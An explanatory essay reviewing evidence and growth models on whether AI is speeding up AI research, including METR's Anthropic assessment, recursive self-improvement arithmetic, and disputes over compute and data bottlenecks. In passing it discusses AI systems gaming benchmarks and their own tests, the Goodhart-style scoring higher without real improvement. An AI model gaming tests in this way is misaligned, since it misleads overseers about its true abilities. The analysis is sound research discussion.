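Much of AI research consists of tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and today's leading models do best on such tasks. The most thorough measurement so far suggests that progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The doubling could also be a one-time gain, and current estimates differ on whether the gains will compound.

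### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's news account *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

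The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which amounts to almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

The figure's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier results or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals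 do. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Unreleased models affected this judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer internal models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, which one could still argue from the public models alone. Brinsa is more cautious. The internal models make a lasting change look more plausible, but Anthropic also had a slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

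METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

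Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

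The finding also concerns "well-specified tasks", the kind found in benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is therefore unclear how far the result applies to messier work. Some of the faster rise could also be overfitting, if Anthropic began training more heavily on tasks that resemble the tests. Still, the index measures the models that the research produces, while most other figures that companies publish measure only how much work goes into it.

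### Code, agent hours and research tasks

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

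By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were running 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that this figure does not measure discoveries, successful experiments or better models. Eight hours in which an agent makes no progress count the same as eight hours in which it finds a better way to train models.

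In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

Success rates on research tasks are more informative, and they vary widely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models).

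Anthropic's tests also show that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it. When Anthropic asked models to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. In another test, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

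To test models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked models to propose the next step. A second model, which could see how the session had ended, rated the proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that their judgement is better than researchers', because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. Anthropic still sees a large gap in choosing goals.

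### From more code to faster progress

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the figure would imply under standard economic assumptions. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that their output depends equally on code and everything else:

output = code^½ × other work^½

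If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.8 times.

The answer hardly changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, as output rises by between 2.75 and 2.91 times in either case. If they are poor substitutes, researchers will respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To have produced eight times the code, they must then have coded at least 23 times as fast, which frees much of their time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

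These sums assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa gives several reasons to doubt this:

- AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though that estimate is very rough.
- AI may help most with the least important code.
- People may build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long-running agent.

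Correcting for the first two lowers the gain to about 2. Kwa's central estimate, as of July, was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A more productive researcher still has to wait for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour at 2.8 times its old level and compute unchanged, research moves only 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

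Staff give much higher figures. In March 2026 the median answer among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and in informal polls in October the average was about twelvefold. One reading of the fourfold figure is that AI is as useful as having every employee think, code and hold meetings at four times normal speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged this very unlikely in April.

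People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it made their tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The trial tested older tools, and METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026. But METR could no longer measure the gain well, partly because a pay cut had changed who took part, and partly because it is hard to time someone who is running several agents at once.

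### When gains compound

None of these measurements shows whether progress will keep speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI alone can keep progress accelerating while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. Anthropic's inputs were not fixed while METR studied it, so a doubled pace does not by itself meet this definition.

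Economists have a simple model of research that makes the condition precise. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from each chip, and L the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to labour. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As the software improves, researchers use up the easy gains, and each further percentage point of improvement takes more work, so growth slows if the number of human researchers is fixed.

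Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in step with A. The growth rate becomes

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

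Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, so that r is 2. Each time the software doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^0.3, or 1.23. The net effect is a pace 1.23 times as fast, so each doubling takes 0.81 of the time of the one before. If we swap the two values, r is one half and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year:

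| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 28 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

Both columns describe AI that does all of its own research and improves its software a thousandfold. Only the first is an intelligence explosion.

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into about five years and four months. This is impossible in reality, and Ord points out that the mathematical model leaves out the time it takes to train each new AI model before it can help with the next. Growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs can currently last three months or more, so by the tenth doubling the mathematical model requires more than one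 doubling per training run. Companies can shorten the loop by improving the same AI model repeatedly after pretraining, but no one knows how much they can shorten it this way. Ord adds that progress can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a fixed date.

### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, reviews the evidence. The main estimates it cites come from the history of three subfields of AI and put r between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

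*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a similar value of r, 1.25, based on work on fields such as computer vision and computer chess, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. With those values, progress accelerates only slowly, because each doubling of the software takes 95% as long as the last. The software would have to double more than 40 times for the pace of progress to rise tenfold, compared with about 11 times when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3. r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how sharply, so an estimate of r just above 1 is weak support for a sudden takeoff.

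These estimates assume that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. The simple model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that enough first-year students would do better research than a famous AI scientist. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much work each chip does on tasks that AI can perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

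Acceleration needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and each gets less attention. The two conditions are

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η measures how strongly better software raises the work done per chip, and μ measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks left to people. σ measures how far extra output on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. In the Amdahl's law example, where σ is 0, AI that did 80% of the work could make research at most five times as fast. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum would be about 62 times as fast.

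Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's data on how long a task AI can complete. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates the efficiency returns at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed 49% of the time. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency was improving. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws where it improved most slowly and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

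Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast. Including that computing power could only make a software explosion harder.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test new training ideas. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, as code and other work did in Kwa's formula. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the chips available for experiments stay the same, research input rises only by a factor of √2, so the return to labour halves. In the first of the two cases above, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and r from 2 to 1, and the pace holds steady instead of accelerating. If experiments matter more than labour, r falls below 1 and the pace declines.

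Estimates of r from past data can hide this, because researchers had more and more computing power throughout the period. Larger experiments may have produced some of the progress that the estimates attribute to labour. If so, r would be lower than 1.2 to 1.9 on fixed hardware.

How much lower depends on whether clever researchers can make do with small experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of its model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. The other version assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and it found that labour and computing power were strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

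Chan and colleagues conclude from this that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs. They leave open whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and better research might improve those predictions. But a method that helps small models sometimes fails on large ones, as the Claude agents' method did.

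In practice, the supply of chips is also growing. Kwa estimates that computing power is currently growing about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by 1.6 each year even if labour stays the same. AI progress could therefore continue to speed up for some time with r below 1, as long as companies keep buying chips at that rate. The acceleration would depend partly on those purchases and would fade when they slowed.

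### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reasons from the result of the Anthropic assessment that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities improve through better software and through more training compute. If the total doubles while compute grows as before, software must have more than doubled. For example, if the two used to contribute one unit each, a doubled total is four units. Compute still supplies one, so software has to supply three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes software progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast.
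2. Software progress depends on labour and on experiments. If they matter equally and experiments have not become more plentiful, labour must have risen by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After some months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it.

Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

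The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. If AI has made overall progress 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps require software progress to be 1.8 times as fast and labour 3.2 times. The staff poll agrees with Cotra's figure, but this is weak support because METR itself treated the poll as very loose evidence. Applying the same two steps in the other direction, from labour to overall progress, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for researchers in July implies that overall progress was only about 1.3 times as fast. His figure covers only coding help and came before several newer models, so it doesn't refute Cotra's, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 in four months would be remarkable.

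The same reasoning also gives some grounds for doubting an explosion. If it takes a ninefold gain in labour to double the pace, doubling it again requires software to contribute seven units instead of three, which takes about 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI labour might well grow that fast. But each further doubling of the pace would require more additional labour than the last, which is the sceptics' main point.

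### The case for a weak loop

By contrast, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. This would put Burtsev's ratio R, which must reach 1 for a loop to sustain itself, between 0.1 and 0.2. Each gain would lead to another only 10% to 20% as large in the next round, and all the subsequent rounds together would add 11% to 25% to the original gain.

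Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that large gains on measures such as code output bring much smaller gains in research progress. Keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources. As ideas get harder to find, better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Cotra accepts that last point and includes it in her third step. She and Naam disagree about whether AI's help is growing fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

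Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration. This now looks wrong, but he wrote on 27 September, nearly six weeks before METR published its report, when the models that revealed the change in trend were not yet public. His argument about diminishing returns still holds, because the pace could double even with a weak loop if enough extra labour went into the research. His estimate describes the loop on the data available at the time, whereas r describes a future in which AI does all the research. The loop could be far too weak for gains to compound today and become strong enough once the remaining tasks no longer have to wait for people. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

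In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to building their successors. But he argues that an explosion also requires each model to bring bigger improvements than the last, with no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this, so that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on test text, while a better model has to improve in many ways at once. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert reckons that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without harming other skills. Another source of friction is that agents duplicate each other's work more as a company assigns more of them to a problem,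 which corresponds to a low λ in the growth model. In Burtsev's ratio, χ is the share of a gain that reaches the next system, so it is low when improvements look good on one measure but never make it into the finished model.

Lambert wrote in March, so he had not seen METR's evidence either. A doubled pace is some evidence against linear progress, but a single increase in pace does not show that progress is exponential. His worry about single numbers applies to METR's index, which is built from the kind of tests on which agents are good at raising scores.

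### Where the estimates part ways

The disagreement depends on a few inputs that nobody has measured well. One is how much AI adds to researchers' output, with figures for Anthropic running from about 2.5 in July to about 10 in November. Another is how much of that output turns into progress when experiments are scarce. Cotra and Greenblatt both give labour about half the weight, and it is unclear from Whitfill and Wu's data whether even that is too high. A third is how fast ideas get harder to find. A fourth is how much skill on well-specified tasks helps in research whose goals are unclear, which is where Lambert expects the losses. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, but don't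 find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

METR's report is relevant to these inputs, but the public version leaves them uncertain. Mowshowitz and Lorica both note its conclusion that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

More measurements of the same kind would help. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old level through 2027, Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's contribution would be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If the pace kept climbing while chips and staff grew no faster than before, Naam's estimate would be hard to defend. To separate the effect of labour from that of experiments, researchers would also need to know how companies divide their spending between people, AI systems that do research and chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments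 to consider making companies report such figures.

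## The dispute over whether missing data would stop an intelligence explosion

The growth models of AI research include labour and chips but not training data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks data will be the obstacle. He argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a company could fully automate AI research and still have no way to make its AI good at most other work. Forethought concludes instead, in its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, that missing data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

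Reed's argument is strong for work whose results appear only in the outside world, often years later, but much weaker for AI research, because a company can test many new methods on its own computers. Forethought's argument holds only once AI can do the research, and only if the delays from missing data don't keep growing.

### A narrow explosion and a broad one

An intelligence explosion could be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at AI research and little else, or broad, covering nearly all work. Reed's essay is about the step from narrow to broad. He doubts that a "datacenter of geniuses" cut off from the economy would work out how to cure Alzheimer's or run a large company.

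Forethought divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI improves until it reaches "AI-human parity", when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI as with only its human researchers. In the second, a narrow intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

The essay is mostly about the second and third phases. Forethought accepts that in the first, missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Skills learned through RL still seem to transfer poorly, and although there is plenty of program code to train on, there is little data that demonstrates research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. If transfer stays poor, a company may have to build data for most parts of a researcher's job, for instance by recording researchers' screens. Forethought therefore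 concludes only that missing data wouldn't stop an explosion that had already begun.

Reed has also argued that the first phase will be slow. He told Transformer in July that AI research depends on many skills that nobody has written down, including running enormous computing clusters and making the chips in them. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that companies would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

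Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is more hopeful about the first phase. In the *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, an August 2026 debate with Patel, he described how a company could create tasks for a model to practise AI research. The model could train hundreds of small models and earn rewards for better results, or look for bugs planted in a training program. He thinks the hardest part to practise is deciding what goes into a very large training run, because a company gets only a few tries. His median forecast for full automation of AI research is around 2031.

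Forethought roughly estimates that parity would raise research labour about tenfold and double the overall pace of AI progress. METR measured about the same pace at Anthropic. That doesn't show that Anthropic has reached parity, because AI could speed up its researchers this much while they still do the parts AI does badly.

### Practice that nobody has recorded

Reed's premise is that AI gets good at what it can practise. Models' abilities are very uneven, whereas they should improve together if training produced one general ability. Companies also seem to add skills one at a time. Reed cites Mechanize, which says an engineer there spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model.

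Reed's second premise is that most jobs have no record for AI to practise on. The internet contains much writing about negotiation, but few records of each move in a negotiation and its result. Reed compares training on writing about negotiation to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the data to train AI to program. He argues that most other kinds of work now lack training data in the same way.

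Experiments on language models support a weaker form of the first premise. In Xi and colleagues' tests, practice in one environment improved performance far more in that environment than in others. But some of the improvement carried over, and larger models may transfer more. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played, though it may have practised on similar games before.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argues that if companies were close to building an AI that learns as people do, they would have little reason to teach models separately to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. That they do so suggests they aren't close, but they may do it simply because it is profitable today. Patel's later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), explains that a company trains a skill once and then sells it in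 billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable.

Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about how much recent progress has depended on human experts. Greenblatt estimated that leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. He thought that RL environments have improved mainly because companies have a better idea of which ones to build and use AI to build them, and that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it.

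The oil comparison is a good reply to the spending figures, since a cheap input can be essential, but it doesn't show how much the last two doublings contributed. A test Greenblatt suggested would help. It would compare a model trained with today's methods and very few experts against one trained with 2024 methods and a great many. The comparison on Patel's website, which attributed more of the progress to data than to model design, covered only pretraining text. Greenblatt thinks most of the improvement in that text came from better filtering, which an automated researcher could do.

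### Learning from much less data

AI would need fewer records of each job if it learned more from each record. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times as large.

A common objection is that evolution gave people the equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a leading model's terabytes of weights. He thinks evolution mostly supplied a good way of learning. Evolution also can't explain why a trained model needs so much data for each further skill, when an educated adult can learn a new programming language from much less.

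Making models bigger would close little of the gap. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss. In a compute-optimal model, limited size and limited data add about equally to the loss. An infinitely large model would remove the part due to size, so the part due to data could double without raising the total. With the law's corrected constants, that doubling would cut the data needed by a factor of about 6.7, which is close to Patel's estimate.

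This calculation measures text prediction, a task people would do very badly. Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site suggested that learning within a prompt is a fairer comparison, and that models may already learn a new language this way from less material than a person needs. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view, at least for short games.

Forethought expects an explosion in AI research to produce much better learners, and it names in-context learning as one of the most likely routes. A model could then learn a job while doing it, without retraining. Forethought thinks this would require the model to keep its memories as internal "thoughts" rather than as text. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel uses a hypothetical example to show why written notes may not be enough. A student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes notes and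 leaves, and the next beginner reads those notes before trying. Patel doubts that even an endless line of such students would learn to play well.

One reader of Patel's essay objected that this plan seems circular, because it relies on AI that learns inefficiently to discover efficient learning. Another reader answered that an inefficient search can still find an efficient method if it uses a lot of resources. The second reader is right in principle, since evolution is an extremely slow search and it produced the human brain. But nobody knows how many resources the search would take for AI, and the blogger Dynomight doubts that we can just copy whatever people do.

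Reed also objects that even an efficient learner learns nothing without data. This is true, but it matters only while the data is missing. Forethought's plan is to develop the learner first and then collect a modest amount of data for each job. To judge that plan, we need to know whether a learning method developed on computer tasks would work on other kinds of task.

### Whether learning algorithms transfer

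Much of Forethought's case depends on its claim that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks don't. Forethought's three examples support different parts of this claim.

AlphaZero learned both chess and Go by the same method, but the two games have a great deal in common. In both, the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, the winner is clear, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Transformer describes a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which self-driving cars improved through repeated rounds of learning, much as AlphaZero did, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slowed each round. A learning method can therefore work in a new field but take much longer there.

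The transformer is better evidence that one network design can learn many things. Researchers developed it for language, and it also turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. But each field needed its own data, often in huge amounts. Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. The transformer's success therefore leaves open whether it can learn from little data.

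Only people, among the three examples, combine breadth with efficiency. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, yet people now use it for string theory. The online essay *Limits to Learning* argues that this example gives individual brains too much credit, because people succeed mostly by imitating what their culture has already worked out, and culture builds up its knowledge slowly, through many failures. Romans were no less intelligent than we are, but over many generations they never invented a number system like ours. Chollet similarly rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2017, arguing that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve much less than people expect.

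This objection only partly weakens the example. A student can still learn physics from far less text than a language model needs, and that is the kind of transfer Forethought's argument requires for existing jobs, which people already know how to do. The history of culture is more relevant to discoveries, where there is nobody to imitate. It suggests that even a superb learner would need many real-world attempts to make them.

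All three examples may also reflect a selection effect. People remember learning methods that spread to many fields and forget those that worked in only one, so we can't infer from a list of successes how often a new method will transfer. But Forethought's claim could hold even if only some methods transfer widely, because a company could try many and keep those that do, provided it can tell which ones they are.

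### Judging progress without the outside world

Reed thinks an isolated AI couldn't tell whether it was really improving. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A school rewarded for exam results may drill its pupils in exam technique, which makes the results a worse measure of what they know. Similarly, an AI that uses its own tests to improve itself could keep scoring higher without getting better at anything outside the laboratory.

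Reed points to SWE-bench, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Programming is one of the easiest fields to grade, so tests of political or business skill would probably be worse. He asks how a test alone could show that one version of Claude had made the next version better at actually becoming president.

Simulations may not help, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. Reed borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody can look up how much people will like a product that isn't on sale, since their preferences show only in what they choose. An AI could simulate customers, but the simulation would be built on the AI's own guesses about them. Similarly, Reed spends weeks planning for each twelve-hour game of the board game *Twilight Imperium*, but his plans are useless within minutes because they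 depend on what the other players do.

Forethought's solution is to test a learning method on tasks that were not used to develop it. A company would develop the method on one set of digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics. It would then try the method on very different digital tasks, such as a complex video game, specialised accounting software and a confusing government computer system, and on a few tasks in the real world. If an AI using the method learned all of these quickly, it would probably learn other jobs quickly too.

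Forethought's position is statistically stronger than one might expect, because testing a method takes far less data than training it. By a simple bound from learning theory, testing one method on 1,000 fresh examples gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the company used those examples to choose among 10,000 methods listed in advance, the margin would rise only to about eight points. Goodhart's law would therefore do limited damage if the test tasks were a fair sample of the real ones. The greater danger is that they are not, since a company can easily collect short tasks with clear results but not 1,000 completed examples of running a business for ten years.

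To address the problem of long tasks, Greenblatt proposes testing models on unfamiliar real tasks that last a few days. He argues that a model that does well on those may also do well over longer periods. This argument is reasonable for long tasks that are mostly a series of short ones. It is less convincing when early results are misleading, as when a company raises this year's profits in ways that lose its customers' trust.

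Reed's argument applies much less to AI research itself. Forethought points out that an AI company has complete access to the place where the work happens, so it can study each failure and build training to correct it. If a new method is supposed to make training cheaper, the company can run it and measure the cost. But Reed's argument still applies when researchers have to decide what counts as a better model. Patel recalls that OpenAI learned GPT-4.5 was disappointing by using it, and he takes this as a sign that researchers need feedback from real use.

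*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a published response to the debate, agrees with Greenblatt about speed but shares some of Reed's concern. It predicts that automated research will be frighteningly fast and will concentrate by default on whatever researchers can measure. Progress could therefore be fast and still subject to Goodhart's law, because an AI could get much better at everything its developers test while its other abilities lag behind.

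### The same handicap at every step

Forethought expects two shortages to slow the narrow explosion. The first begins at what it calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Until now, developers have brought their data closer to this ceiling by, for example, removing bad text and hiring specialists. Above the ceiling there is no data left to collect, so an AI would have to think for a long time to produce a better solution than any it had seen and then train on it, or devise tasks harder than any that exist. Forethought thinks this will work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it expects each improvement to take more effort.

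The second shortage is of data about new methods. Today's models learned about the transformer design from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The AI could write a report, but a model that needs many examples won't learn much from one. It might match human researchers on the old methods and then fall behind them on its own invention. To avoid this, it would have to write many varied examples or get better at learning from few. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax".

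It argues that neither shortage would stop the acceleration, since both make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose the first step would have taken four months and the second would have taken one. If missing data makes each take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

The arithmetic is correct for a constant delay. More generally,

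new ratio between steps = old ratio × growth of the delay from one step to the next

In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, each doubling of the software took 0.81 times as long as the one before. A constant delay has a growth of 1, so the ratio stays at 0.81. If the delay itself becomes 1.3 times as large at every step, the ratio is 0.81 × 1.3, or about 1.05, and each step takes longer than the last. A third possibility is that the delay grows for a while and then levels off. The table shows how many months each step would take in these cases, starting from a step that would take a year without any delay:

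| Step | No delay | Always 1.5-fold | Starts at 1.5-fold, grows 1.3-fold per step | Rises from 1.5-fold to threefold by step 4, then stays there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 22.1 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

The last column may be the most realistic for new methods. The first method that AI invents will probably have much in common with what people have written about, and each later one will have less. The delay would grow as the human material became less useful and stop growing once it was no use. In that case, someone watching the first three or four steps would see no acceleration and might conclude that the explosion had failed, even though it would start later.

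The more strongly an explosion is accelerating, the more the delay can grow at each step without ending the acceleration. If each step would otherwise take 0.81 times as long as the one before, the delay would have to grow by more than 23% per step to end it. In Forethought's example, where the second step takes a quarter of the time, the delay would have to grow more than fourfold. But the values in the economic model GATE give a ratio of 0.95, so growth of just over 5% would be enough. Forethought's argument is therefore much stronger for people who already expected a sudden explosion.

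There is little direct evidence on whether the delay would grow. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* reports that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. But the growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so only difficulty beyond the past trend should count as evidence of a growing delay.

The self-training experiments suggest that the quality of the checker matters most. In R-Zero, the answer key that the model made for itself became less accurate in every round, which is the kind of handicap that grows. Running a program or checking a formal proof stays just as reliable when the AI is far better than people. Research taste has no such check, but much of AI research does, so the delay there seems more likely to level off, although experiments on larger models cost more.

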